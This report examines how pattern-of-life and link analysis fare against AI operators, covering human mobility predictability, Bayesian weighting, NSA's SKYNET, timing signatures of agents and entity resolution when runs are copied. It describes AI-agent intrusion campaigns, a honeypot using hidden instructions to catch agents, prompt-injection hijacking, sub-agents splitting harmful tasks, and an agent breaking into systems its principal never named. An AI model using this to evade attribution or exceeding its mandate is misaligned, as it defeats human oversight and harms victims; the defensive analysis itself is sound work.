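# Pattern-of-life and link analysis against an AI adversary: which assumptions fail and what can replace them

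## What do pattern-of-life and link analysis do?

Intelligence services, armies and police forces use pattern-of-life analysis and link analysis to work out who is dangerous. In pattern-of-life analysis, analysts observe a target over time and record its habits so they can identify it, predict what it will do or notice when it departs from habit. In link analysis, they draw people, accounts, objects and events as nodes, draw the relations between them as ties, and reason from the graph. Analysts usually use the two together, because a person's routine includes the people they meet, who are often the next ones worth watching.

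Analysts developed both methods against human targets, such as smugglers and insurgents, and both methods assume that targets sleep, are in one place at a time, and have to talk to each other to act together. An AI system that carries out a hostile operation may not fit any of these assumptions. Some of the usual inferences would then fail, and analysts would need other regularities to replace them. Which inferences fail depends on how they work against people.

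### From records to a routine

Both methods mostly use metadata, which records who took part in a communication or transaction, when, where and how much, but not its content. For a phone call, the metadata includes the two numbers, the time, the length and usually the mast that carried the call.

Military signals staff worked from such records long before phone companies kept them. They call the messages that pass between a sender and an intended recipient "traffic". The National Cryptologic Foundation's *The History of Traffic Analysis* (2014) defines traffic analysis as the study of traffic by unintended recipients. *Intro Traffic Analysis*, a US government text, distinguishes this work from codebreaking. The traffic analyst reconstructs the radio network and its call-sign system, and can learn about an enemy's intentions without reading a message. If one station sends a short signal to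 five others every morning and all five answer within minutes, the first is probably a headquarters. If one of the five then transmits from a new position each day, its unit is probably on the march.

The next step is to tie the records to an entity, which is easy to get wrong. When the commander of the German fleet put to sea before the Battle of Jutland in 1916, a station on land took over his call sign. British signals analysts knew of this practice, but officers who did not know of it, or discounted it, took accurate intercepts of the call sign as evidence that he was still in port.

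Once analysts have linked records to a person, they can build a baseline of that person's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008) describes how US special operations forces used intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) to do this in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2004 and 2007. The insurgents were "low-contrast" enemies, who looked like the civilians around them until they struck. Aircraft with video cameras therefore watched known or suspected sites and individuals around the clock. After enough hours, the video analysts could recognise a man by his gait, dress, companions and way of parking, and could see when he did something unusual. Tracking the network around Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of such surveillance and reconnaissance before the airstrike that killed him.

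Flynn and colleagues acknowledge the limits of each source. Intercepted signals may locate a phone without revealing who holds it. Video can follow a person without identifying him, and an informant may know what someone intends but not where he is. The cameras also had a narrow field of view, which made them of little use for searching a city, so the aircraft needed a "start point", a lead from an informant, a detainee or an intercept. The article cites hundreds of successful raids, but this is testimony from serving officers, and it doesn't give an error rate because it leaves out the people whom analysts watched for days and misread.

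Activity-based intelligence depends less on knowing the target beforehand. *Foundational technologies for activity-based intelligence* (Llinas and Scrofani, 2014) defines it as a discipline that focuses analysis and later collection on the activity and transactions of an entity, a population or an area. Trajectory's *A Better Toolbox* contrasts it with Cold War practice, in which agencies looked for tanks, ships and aircraft, which were easy to find and difficult to stop. With the newer approach, agencies collect data on activity over a wide area and often store it to search later.

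The approach came out of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and practitioners still argue over its definition, according to Trajectory's *Activity-Based Intelligence in Mixed Reality*. They share four rules. Analysts attach a place and time to every item of data, combine sources before studying any one of them closely, favour no type of source over another, and treat old data as potentially as useful as new. The chemical attack in Syria on 21 August 2013 is a standard example. The US government said afterwards that in the three days before the attack it had collected reports from human sources, intercepts and imagery that it associated with preparations. Advocates think analysts might have seen the attack coming if they had placed all of it on one map, by time and location. That is plausible but untestable, and the relevant items are much easier to pick out once the date and place are known.

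### From one suspect to a network

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Criminal Intelligence Manual for Analysts* (2011) divides link analysis into seven steps. The analyst gathers the files, picks out the relevant entities (people, organisations, number plates, addresses) and enters them in an association matrix, a grid in which every pair of entities shares one cell. A code in the cell records the type of link and whether it is confirmed or suspected. The analyst then counts each entity's links, draws a first chart and redraws it until no lines cross.

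The manual's worked example has five people and three venues. Erle and Wilford have four links each, while Lachlan has one. Erle and Wilford are the obvious people to look at first, but some of their links are only suspected, and a simple count gives a rumour the same weight as a signed company record. Network researchers refine the count with centrality measures, which score a node by its position in the graph. The manual also allows the analyst to draw a hypothesised line between two officers of the same club when no report connects them directly. In the manual, the finished chart is a tool for forming hypotheses about the group, such as who is central, which names appear to be aliases, which three people's removal would sever a supply network, and who could take over from them.

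Analysts also extend the chart to new people and places. IALEIA, the international association of law enforcement intelligence analysts, lists finding new conspirators among the uses of association analysis. Flynn and colleagues describe a physical version, nodal analysis, in which an aircraft follows a target from place to place while analysts note every location and person he visits. Each of these can become a new start point.

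The same procedure works on phone records, without aircraft. One "hop" from a suspect's number covers every number it has contacted, and a second hop covers the contacts of those numbers. Bamzai and Nitze, two members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), give an example in their statement on the USA Freedom Act, the law that governed this collection. Person A talks to B, and B talks to a senior terrorist leader, C. Investigators know about A and C but not B. A single hop from A finds B's number, but investigators may lack the legal grounds to go further because they have no evidence against B. Two hops from A show that B may connect A to C.

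The drawback of link analysis is the volume of records it pulls in. The board's chairman, Klein, notes in his own statement to the same PCLOB report that 14 court orders in one year produced 434 million records on more than 19 million phone numbers. That is roughly 1.4 million numbers per order, and nearly all of them must belong to people with no part in terrorism. A tie to a suspect is therefore usually a weak reason to look at someone.

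### How much a sign is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to say how weak. In its odds form it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability if it is false. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick reports on trials of Bayes' theorem at the Central Intelligence Agency, where he was an analyst. His example is the movement of foreign troops to a border. If an analyst thinks this movement is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2, and prior odds of 1 to 10 on war would become 1 to 5. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves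 the odds unchanged, even if it looks alarming.

The prior matters as much as the evidence. If a population of 10 million includes 100 hostile people, a test might catch 90% of them and raise a false alarm on 0.1% of everyone else. A flag is then strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, but the prior odds are about 1 to 100,000, so the posterior odds are only about 1 to 111. The test flags 90 hostile people and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about 0.9% of those flagged are hostile. Any attempt to screen a whole population by its metadata, as the US National Security Agency did with its SKYNET programme, has the same problem.

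If analysts apply the test to 200 contacts of a known suspect, and 10 of them are hostile, the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the posterior odds are about 47 to 1, so a flagged person is almost certainly hostile. A start point such as a known suspect is valuable because it lets link analysis narrow the population, which raises the prior odds. Observing routines supplies the likelihood ratio.

A second test can have a similar effect if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, 81 hostile people and about 10 innocent ones would fail both tests, so about 89% of those flagged would be hostile. But if one test is for phone calls at 3 a.m. and the other is for car journeys at 3 a.m., anyone who works nights may fail both, and the second test adds very little.

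Zlotnick found this problem in the analysis of crises too. When a large country has already threatened a small neighbour and put its forces on alert, an analyst who doubts that it will invade usually believes that it is applying pressure short of war. Troop movements fit that belief almost as well as they fit an invasion, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Zlotnick also notes that evidence weakens with age. Soviet assurances in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was defensive became weaker evidence of Soviet policy with each month that passed. He adds that analysts judge a report's truth partly by whether they already believe its conclusion, which is one reason to expect scepticism about refugees who claimed to have seen missiles near Havana. Zlotnick thinks these difficulties affect every way of weighing intelligence, and that a formula merely exposes them. That seems right,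 so the numbers above are best cases.

### Five assumptions about people

Every likelihood ratio in this kind of work depends on a belief about how targets behave. Five such beliefs do most of the work.

| Assumption | What it licenses an analyst to infer | The human property behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine: the target rests, stays in one place at a time and repeats itself | Where the target lives and works, where it will be at a given hour, and that a break in habit may mean something | People have bodies, which need sleep and food and can be in only one place |
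| Identity: behind a set of traces stands one lasting individual who can be told from others | That this month's records and last month's concern the same target, and that an arrest removes that target | A person has one body and one continuous life, with a face, gait and memory of their own |
| Association: people who act together must communicate, and usually had ties beforehand | That a suspect's contacts may include accomplices, and that a go-between joins two groups | People cannot read each other's minds, and they tend to trust those they already know |
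| Preparation: planning an attack leaves traces outside the planner's head before the attack | That purchases, scouting trips, rehearsals or messages point to a coming attack | People need time, equipment and help, and most cannot keep a complicated plan entirely in their heads |
| Baseline: normal behaviour is stable and distinct enough for hostile behaviour to stand out | That unusual behaviour deserves a closer look | Most people live in fairly regular ways and change them slowly |

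These assumptions sometimes fail, even for people. The German call sign in 1916 defeated the identity assumption for a time, and insurgents who live like their neighbours weaken the baseline assumption. The methods still work despite many such failures, because an assumption only has to hold often enough to keep the likelihood ratio well above 1.

When an assumption fails, the likelihood ratio can drop because fewer hostile people show the sign or because more innocent people do. In the population of 10 million, suppose most hostile operators stop showing the sign, so the test catches 9% of them instead of 90%. The ratio drops from 900 to 90, and analysts find 9 hostile people among about 10,000 flagged. If hostile people instead behave as before but ten times as many innocent people show the sign, the ratio also drops to 90, and analysts have to read about 100,000 files to find the same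 90 hostile people. Targets without human habits would cause the first kind of failure. The second would occur if many lawful users began to behave in ways that once distinguished attackers.

The UN manual, written with criminals in mind, warns analysts against "mirror imaging", which means projecting their own way of thinking or their own values onto a target. The five assumptions involve a deeper kind of projection, in which the analyst assumes that the target has a body, a single life and a need for company, as a human target does.

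### Models, agents and operators

In discussing AI, this report distinguishes between models, harnesses and agents. A model here is a language model, which is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. By itself, it only produces text. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. It may let the model run commands, search the web or send messages, and it feeds the results back to the model. A model running in such a loop is an agent. An agent asked to book a flight can search for fares, choose one, fill in the form and try another card if the payment fails, without a person choosing each step.

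An AI operator is an AI system that chooses and carries out an operation's actions, whether or not a person set the goal. Its principal is the person or organisation, if any, on whose behalf it acts. The five assumptions hold to very different degrees in the three cases that follow.

- **A person using AI tools.** A fraudster asks a model to write convincing letters, then decides whom to send them to and sends them. The person is still the operator, so the routine, contacts and preparations of a human being are all there to find, although the model may have done some of the work that once required an accomplice.
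- **A person directing an autonomous agent.** The person sets a goal and perhaps checks on progress, while the agent picks the targets and takes the steps. There is now an AI operator with a human principal. The principal still sleeps, pays bills and knows people, but their habits may have little connection with the timing or method of the operation.
- **An AI acting on no one's instructions.** The system pursues a goal, or takes a harmful step towards a permitted goal, that nobody asked for. Someone built the model and someone is probably paying for the computers, but neither is the principal of the hostile act, and a search for the person who ordered it will find no one.

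The last two cases can occur within a single operation. If an agent follows its instructions for a day and then breaks into a system that its principal never mentioned, it has a principal for the first day's work but not for the break-in. The victim's records may look the same whether or not a principal directed the intrusion. An analyst who asks only whether an intrusion is hostile is therefore using what Zlotnick calls a catch-all hypothesis, which needs dividing before anyone can judge the evidence. For example, a nightly pause in activity is good evidence of a person at a keyboard. It is weaker evidence of a person directing an agent, and if the system is acting on its own, the pause may mean only that a scheduled job ended.

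## How do routines give people away, and does an AI operator have any?

A routine is useful to an analyst if it repeats, which makes the target predictable, and if it differs from other people's routines, which lets the analyst tell whose it is. Researchers have measured both properties in mobile phone records.

### How regular people are

González, Hidalgo and Barabási (2008), in *Understanding individual human mobility patterns*, followed 100,000 people, chosen at random from more than 6 million mobile phone users, for six months. Whenever one of them made or received a call or text, the phone company recorded which mast handled it. A mast covered about 3 square kilometres on average, so the data could place a person in a neighbourhood but not in a building. Because people phone in bursts separated by long silences, the researchers also checked their results on 206 people whose positions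 were recorded every two hours for a week.

They calculated how likely a person was to be back at their first recorded location after a given number of hours. For someone wandering at random, this probability would fall smoothly with time, but for the phone users it peaked at 24, 48 and 72 hours. The researchers also ranked each person's places by how often that person was there. The chance of finding someone at a place was roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the favourite place was about twice as likely as the second and three times as likely as the third. One user had 186 records from 12 places, and 163 of them came from just two places. People keep going home, so they don't drift away from where they started like the banknotes that earlier researchers had used to estimate human travel.

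Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, measured this regularity as a single number. They took three months of phone records on 50,000 people who had visited more than two places and used their phones at least once every two hours on average, then dropped the 5,000 with the most gaps. For each person they estimated the entropy, meaning the average uncertainty about where the person will be in the next hour, given the person's past locations. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely places. If the typical user had moved at random between their usual places, the entropy would have been about 6 bits, equivalent to 2⁶ = 64 equally likely places. When the researchers accounted for how often and in what order people visited places, it was about 0.8 bits, or 2^0.8 = 1.74 places.

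A result from information theory, Fano's inequality, converts the entropy into a limit on prediction:

**S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)**

S is the entropy, N is the number of places the person visits, and Π is the largest share of hours for which any method could predict the right place. H(Π) is −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π), the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right. The other term covers the hours when the prediction is wrong and the person could be at any of the remaining N − 1 places. For a person with 75 places and a Π of 0.93, H(Π) is 0.366 and the other term is 0.07 × 6.21 = 0.435. The sum is 0.80 bits, which matches the typical user's entropy, so the limit is about 93%. The number of places makes little difference, since with 22 places the limit would still be about 91%.

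Contrary to their expectations, Song and colleagues found that people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres had about the same limit on predictability as those who stayed within ten. A smuggler who drives all week may therefore be no harder to predict than a shopkeeper.

The 93% is an upper limit, and an analyst may fall far short of it. For a lower limit, Song and colleagues measured how often people were at their most usual place for that hour of the week. The average was 70%, rising to about 90% at night and dropping around lunchtime and in the early evening. Weekends were about as regular as weekdays, so working hours can't fully explain the regularity.

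The ceiling on predictability is high mostly because people stay where they are. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) used phone location data from 604 people, most of them at the Technical University of Denmark. When they divided the data into hours and the map into squares 1.7 kilometres wide, guessing that a person was in the same square as an hour earlier was right 88% of the time, and the ceiling was about 96%. When they removed the time people spent in one place and predicted only where each person went next, the ceiling dropped to 71%, and a simple method that guessed from the person's current place was right 40% of the time. Analysts can therefore be fairly confident that a target is at home at 3 a.m., but much less confident about where he will go when he leaves.

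The ceiling on predictability is also high outside rich countries. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, by Lu, Wetter and colleagues, puts it at 88% for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. The regularity doesn't depend on physical travel either. *Entropy and the Predictability of Online Life* (2013) applies similar measures to players of Pardus, an online game, and reports that their characters' movements through the game world are almost as predictable as people's movements on the ground. A human intruder who never leaves a desk may therefore have a routine, and an AI operator's lack of travel doesn't prove that it has none.

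### How well a routine identifies someone

People's routines also differ enough to single them out. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave the hour and the nearest mast. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to pick out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helps little. In the paper's formula, uniqueness declines as roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

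The share of people that four points single out depends on the population. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone Location Data* puts it at nearly 75% for Shenzhen, China. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. They were testing some critics' argument that the high figures came from small datasets and would fall sharply for a whole country. Their estimate uses three months of records on a million people and a statistical model of larger populations. The lower bound they derive without the model is only 22% for four points, but it rises to 87% for five.

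To name someone whose record is unique in a dataset, an analyst still needs the four points from another source, such as a card payment or a sighting by an informant. The routine can then identify the person much as a fingerprint would. If a suspect replaces their phone but keeps sleeping at the same address and visiting the same garage, analysts may be able to connect the two phones. Farzanehfar and colleagues also shuffled each person's records so that the times no longer matched the places, and uniqueness barely changed. A person's mix of places and active hours was identifying even without a record of when they were at each place.

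### From a routine to a suspect

A unique and predictable person is usually harmless, so analysts need some way to connect a routine with danger. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes one attempt, a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The agency had the phone records of a few known couriers and wanted to find other phones used in similar ways. It searched about 55 million phones that had been active in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Analysts reduced each phone's metadata to 80 features of its calls and travel. They deliberately left out chains of contacts from known suspects, so the search was close to a test of pattern-of-life analysis without link analysis.

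The known couriers travelled more than most people in Pakistan, but travel alone was a poor test. The analysts trained a detector on six of the seven known couriers, checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each courier, using 100,000 random phones to represent innocent people. When set to catch half of the couriers, a simple detector that compared each phone with the average courier raised a false alarm on 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced this to 0.18%. The rate dropped to 0.008% when the analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

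Even 0.008% of 55 million phones is 4,400, and 0.18% is 99,000, so unless there were thousands of couriers, most of the people flagged would have been innocent. The agency was encouraged that it already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, since a random list of 500 would have included fewer than one. The detector was clearly doing better than chance. But among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring was one that the analysts attributed to Ahmed Zaidan, whom they recorded as a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. This appears to have been a false alarm, because Zaidan ran Al Jazeera's bureau in Islamabad, and a reporter who covers militants may well travel much as their couriers do.

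The validation was weak. With seven couriers, catching half means catching three or four, so a single phone could greatly change the result. A critic quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* considered the training data insufficient and unrepresentative. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told the magazine that such a small training set could make the results look too good.

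The method was also partly circular. When NSA analysts added numbers from intelligence reports, they kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns, so they partly trained the detector to find what they already considered suspicious. Analysts may have chosen to watch the 21 phones on the list for similar reasons, which would weaken those phones as evidence too. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* adds that outsiders don't know whether the agency later refined the method, abandoned it or acted on its results. The slides show that routines can narrow a search, but they don't give a reliable error rate for the method in use.

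### Guessing where an intruder works

Investigators of computer intrusions can often tell when an intruder sleeps, though they rarely know where. They collect the times at which the intruder logged in, entered commands and compiled malicious software (turned its code into a program that could run). They plot these times by hour and day of the week and look for a block of activity followed by a long gap. Then they look for a time zone in which the block would match an ordinary working day.

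FireEye, a security company, did this in its 2014 report on APT28, a group it linked to the Russian government. The group seems to have kept regular office hours. FireEye found that it had compiled more than 96% of its malware samples between Monday and Friday, and more than 89% between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the time zone then used by Moscow and St Petersburg.

The working-hours pattern is weaker evidence of who the intruder was than the percentages make it seem. A time zone covers many countries, and the one in this case also included Georgia and the United Arab Emirates. The pattern fits two groups in the same zone equally well, so its likelihood ratio is 1. It is more useful for choosing between Moscow and Washington, provided that the intruder doesn't work nights and the clock was right. But if a computer's clock is wrong, a thousand timestamps from it are all wrong together, so they aren't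 a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Working hours are best used to support a conclusion that rests on other evidence.

The method also assumes that the person choosing the actions is awake when they happen. This is nearly always true of a human intruder, except when scripts he scheduled run later.

### How fast AI operators work

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had directed Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. People intervened at perhaps four to six decision points in each hacking campaign, for instance to approve moving from reconnaissance to exploitation or to decide which data to take. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second.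 These figures are Anthropic's own, but as the model's provider it could see instructions that the victims could not.

In the GTG-1002 case, people directed an autonomous agent that did not need to work the same hours they did between their decisions. An investigator who plotted every request by hour would mostly see the model's activity, and the few human decisions would be hard to pick out.

In JADEPUFFER, a campaign of ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data for payment), an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds, according to the security company Sysdig. This is a single measurement, and Sysdig has a commercial interest in it: the figure appears in Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, which announces a Sysdig product for controlling agents. A skilled person might sometimes be that quick, but no person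 could keep it up after every failure, day and night, for a week. One repair doesn't show that the agent could either.

The AI operators in these two cases were faster than people, but an experiment with ordinary web browsing suggests that they can also be slower. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared people, agents and bots (programs that follow predefined rules) on a copy of a shopping website. Each visitor had to put certain goods in a basket, such as two wireless mice within a budget. The dataset has 72 visits by 12 people, 432 by bots and 216 by agents.

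| Median per visit | People | Bots | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 14 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Time from first to last request | 39.4 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 43.6 seconds |
| Gap between one request and the next | 586 milliseconds | 395 milliseconds | 3,220 milliseconds |

The agents took about as long as the people to finish a visit, but their median gap between requests was more than five times as long. Fourteen requests over 39 seconds would be about three seconds apart if evenly spaced, but the people's median gap was 0.6 seconds, so they seem to have made requests in bursts with long pauses between them, probably while they read the page. The agents' requests would be about 4.6 seconds apart if evenly spaced, which is much closer to their actual median. These are rough calculations from medians, but they suggest that the agents were steadier than the people and no faster.

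The gaps are probably long because an agent has to wait for its model before each step. In a separate experiment, Xu and Li had eight models answer questions about a text and recorded median response times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. A gap of three seconds is within that range. The agents on the shopping site all used models from one family, so the exact figure may not hold for other families.

This is consistent with the account of GTG-1002. An agent may spend three seconds deciding to run a scanning program, which then sends hundreds of requests in the next few seconds. Several agents may also work at once. The speed a victim sees therefore depends on the tools and the number of agents as well as the model, so an AI operator can produce both fast and slow traffic.

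Xu and Li also trained four classifiers to distinguish the three kinds of visitor using 40 features of their visits, including timing, clicks and pointer movements. Average accuracy was 95.8%, and all four classifiers recognised every human visit in the test. But the test included only 24 human visits, which came from four people. Even if the visits had been independent, zero errors in 24 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. Timing features noticeably improved the classifiers, but Xu and Li consider the gaps between requests unreliable indicators because they are easy to alter.

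Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, made an earlier attempt to use timing on real attackers. In late 2024 they set up a honeypot, a decoy server meant to attract intruders. It sent visitors hidden instructions that a language model might follow and an ordinary script would ignore. If a visitor followed them, the researchers used its response time to judge whether it was a model or a person, since a person would need longer to read and reply. In about three months they recorded more than 8 million hacking attempts and identified eight possible AI agents. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 have made that early count useless as a guide to how common such agents are now. The design is still instructive because response time was informative only in combination with the hidden instructions. An agent responds more slowly than a script but faster than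 a person writing a considered reply, so a delay by itself could come from any of the three.

### What replaces the body clock

An AI operator lacks the signs that depend most directly on a body. It doesn't sleep, so analysts can't infer its time zone from when it sleeps. It doesn't commute, and it has no home or workplace where aircraft could wait for it. It also doesn't have to be in one place at a time. It can act through servers in Frankfurt and Singapore in the same second, and an investigator who found either building would at most learn about a hosting company's customer. SKYNET's features would be useless, because they describe how someone carries and uses a phone.

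An AI operator may still be extremely regular. If an agent is active in every hour of every day for a month, the entropy of its hourly activity is zero, and anyone can predict with complete accuracy that it will be active in the next hour. This doesn't help identify who is behind it, because any other agent that runs without a break has the same pattern. The records of phone users were revealing because people were both predictable and different from each other, but AI operators can be predictable without being different.

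An AI agent pauses at every step while the model responds. This delay is hard to avoid entirely, so it may help to show that a visitor is an agent. But thousands of lawful users of the same model and harness will have similar delays. Its length also varies with how much text the model writes and how busy the provider's computers are. The delay may help to narrow down the model, but it's unlikely to identify the customer.

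Usage limits can produce a longer rhythm. Model providers often limit how much an account can use in a given period. If the allowance renews every five hours, an operator that keeps using it up will stop and resume on a five-hour cycle. Five cycles take 25 hours, so the pauses come an hour later each day. A person who sleeps at night and goes to work would not keep such a timetable for long. An investigator who found this pattern would learn something about the type of account behind the operation, though many customers have the same type. An operator running on its principal's own computers would have no such limit.

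Other rhythms come from the way people launch agents. An engineer or a scheduling program may start a hundred runs at once and give them all the same time limit, so they also end together. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, started and stopped in batches like this. Human accomplices rarely begin work in the same second, so a shared start is good evidence of a common launcher, though it doesn't show that whoever launched the runs intended an attack.

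An AI operator's activity may also reveal the working hours of a human principal. Someone has to set the goal, approve the risky steps and read the results, and that person needs sleep. If an operation regularly halts at the end of a phase and resumes at 9 a.m. Beijing time, an investigator has some reason to suspect that a person there is directing it. The inference is riskier when an AI is acting on no one's instructions. Engineers may start and stop its runs during their working day without knowing what it is doing, and an investigator could mistake their hours for a principal's.

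Even where there is a principal, the evidence is thin. Suppose investigators can identify five human decisions in a campaign, in line with Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002, and all five fall within the same ten hours of the day. If the decisions came at random times around the clock, the chance that they would all fit into some ten-hour window would be 5 × (10/24)⁴, or about 15%. The likelihood ratio in favour of a person with a working day is therefore less than 7, even assuming that person never works late. With 20 decisions, the chance of such a coincidence drops to less than one in 800,000.

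An intruder who types his own commands can leave 20 timestamps in an afternoon, although they are far from independent. The principal of an AI operator might need several campaigns to make 20 decisions, and victims would see each one only as a pause before a new phase, if they saw it at all. Investigators could pool the decisions from four or five campaigns, but only if they already had good reason to think the same people were behind all of them.

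## What counts as one suspect when the operator can be copied?

Analysts can add up the evidence about a suspect only if they know which records belong to that suspect. Statisticians call this step entity resolution. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes it as merging databases while removing duplicates within and across them. The job is easy if every record carries a unique identifier, such as a birth number, that two records share exactly when they refer to the same entity, but intruders don't leave identifiers like that.

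Names are a poor way to identify people. Binette and Steorts mention 15,980 papers in MEDLINE, an index of medical research, that have a "J. Lee" among their authors, who can't all be the same person. Requiring records to match exactly causes the opposite error, treating one person as two. Under a law in the US state of Georgia, a typing error in one record could put a voter's registration on hold.

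### Scoring a match

The standard method, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised in 1969, gives each pair of records a score. For each trait, the analyst estimates m, the chance that two records of the same entity share it, and u, the chance that two records of unrelated entities do. If the records share the traits, the score is:

**score = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(m₁/u₁) + log₂(m₂/u₂) + …**

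This is Bayes' rule with m/u as the likelihood ratio, and the logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Each extra bit in the score doubles the odds. If the records disagree on a trait, the analyst instead adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

Some human traits are strong evidence of a match. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the method behind a record-linkage program, suggests an m of about 0.98 for date of birth, since a few dates contain errors, and a u of about 0.0001. A shared date of birth therefore adds about 13 bits of evidence, compared with about one for a shared sex. Analysts accept pairs that score above an upper threshold, reject those below a lower one and examine the rest by hand. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) notes that, for given error rates, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to examine.

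Now suppose investigators have records of two intrusions by AI agents. Before comparing the records, they put the odds that the same operator carried out both intrusions at one in a million, or −19.9 bits. Both sets of records show the same model fingerprint, with an m of 0.9 and a u of 0.1. The match adds log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, which raises the odds to only about 1 to 111,000.

If the two intruders instead used the same private credential, such as a secret key to a rented server, u might be one in a million. With m at 0.9 again, since an operator sometimes changes keys, the credential adds 19.8 bits and brings the odds to about even. The odds are no higher because a million records form about 500 billion pairs, of which only about 500,000 would be genuine matches at the prior odds. The credential would match in 450,000 of those genuine pairs and in about 500,000 unrelated ones.

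The fingerprint and the credential together would make the odds about 8 to 1 if they are independent. But if a software product comes with a built-in key, everyone who shares the key also shares the product's fingerprint, so the fingerprint adds no further evidence.

The credential is also weaker evidence if it may have leaked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, that people often leave agents' keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds a key can use it. If a leak raised u to one in a thousand, the shared key would add only 9.8 bits, and without other evidence the odds would be about 1 to 1,100.

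### What copying does to identity

The score is based on the assumption that two records either belong to one entity or don't. This is true of people, even if analysts never find out which, but for an AI operator the answer can depend on how analysts define "one entity".

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the "instance" as its basic unit, which is roughly one chat session with its own user and history or, for an agent, one run. If a user goes back to an earlier point in a session and continues from there in two directions, there are two instances with a shared past. For example, an agent might spend a day mapping a company's network before someone starts two runs from its saved history. Both runs' histories include that day's work, and there is no more reason to identify one than the other as the agent that did it. The two runs may then attack different targets,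 and stopping one does not affect the other.

Runs can also follow one another. When one run reaches its time limit, its successor may start with only the notes the earlier run left. When a new person takes over someone's work, analysts sometimes notice the change in habits, but a successor with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) will probably work in much the same way as the earlier run. An investigator who questioned the successor could learn nothing reliable about the earlier run beyond what the notes contain. A name may help analysts follow an agent, as with the named agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but a copy or successor can use the same name.

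One operator may also work through many accounts. Chan and colleagues point out that the tokens that give software access to a service don't identify an agent across services. A user can combine models from different providers into one system, and none of the providers would see the whole system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent could divide a harmful task among sub-agents it creates. Each account would then hold a fragment of the task that might look harmless.

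Thousands of unrelated customers may use the same model. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, could tell six agent products apart on a test website, but this identified the product, not the customer. Three of the six products ran on the same model, so some of the identifying signal came from the harness. A product's fingerprint becomes less informative as the product becomes more popular. If half of all agent traffic came from one product, u would be about 0.5, and a match on its fingerprint would add less than one bit of evidence.

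A single account can also hide several operators. According to NIST, people commonly share their logins with agents or run agents under their own computer accounts, so an organisation may struggle to tell the agent from the person. Records under one employee's name could then come from the employee, her agent, or a thief with her password. They could also come from her agent after an attacker has hijacked it by planting instructions in a page it reads. Ordinary entity resolution would put all these records in one file because the account name matches.

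### Which unit to track

Analysts can't estimate m and u until they have decided what the two records are supposed to have in common. Suppose 100 runs make equal use of one account. Seeing that account in two records settles whether they share an account, but the odds that they come from the same run are still only 1 to 99, or −6.6 bits.

| Unit | What tracking it allows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
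| Weights | The developer can correct or withdraw the model, and analysts can expect similar weaknesses in every copy | Lawful users have the same model, and a developer can't recall weights it has released to the public |
| Run | Investigators can reconstruct what one agent did, and a provider can stop it | It may last only hours, and a successor can continue its work |
| Account | A provider can suspend it and look up who pays for it | Several operators may share an account, and one operator may have many |
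| Principal | Police can make an arrest, and governments can impose sanctions | There may be no principal, or the principal may not have ordered the act |
| Operation (actions that serve one goal, whoever carries them out) | Defenders can connect incidents and anticipate the next target | It names nobody, and unrelated incidents may look alike |

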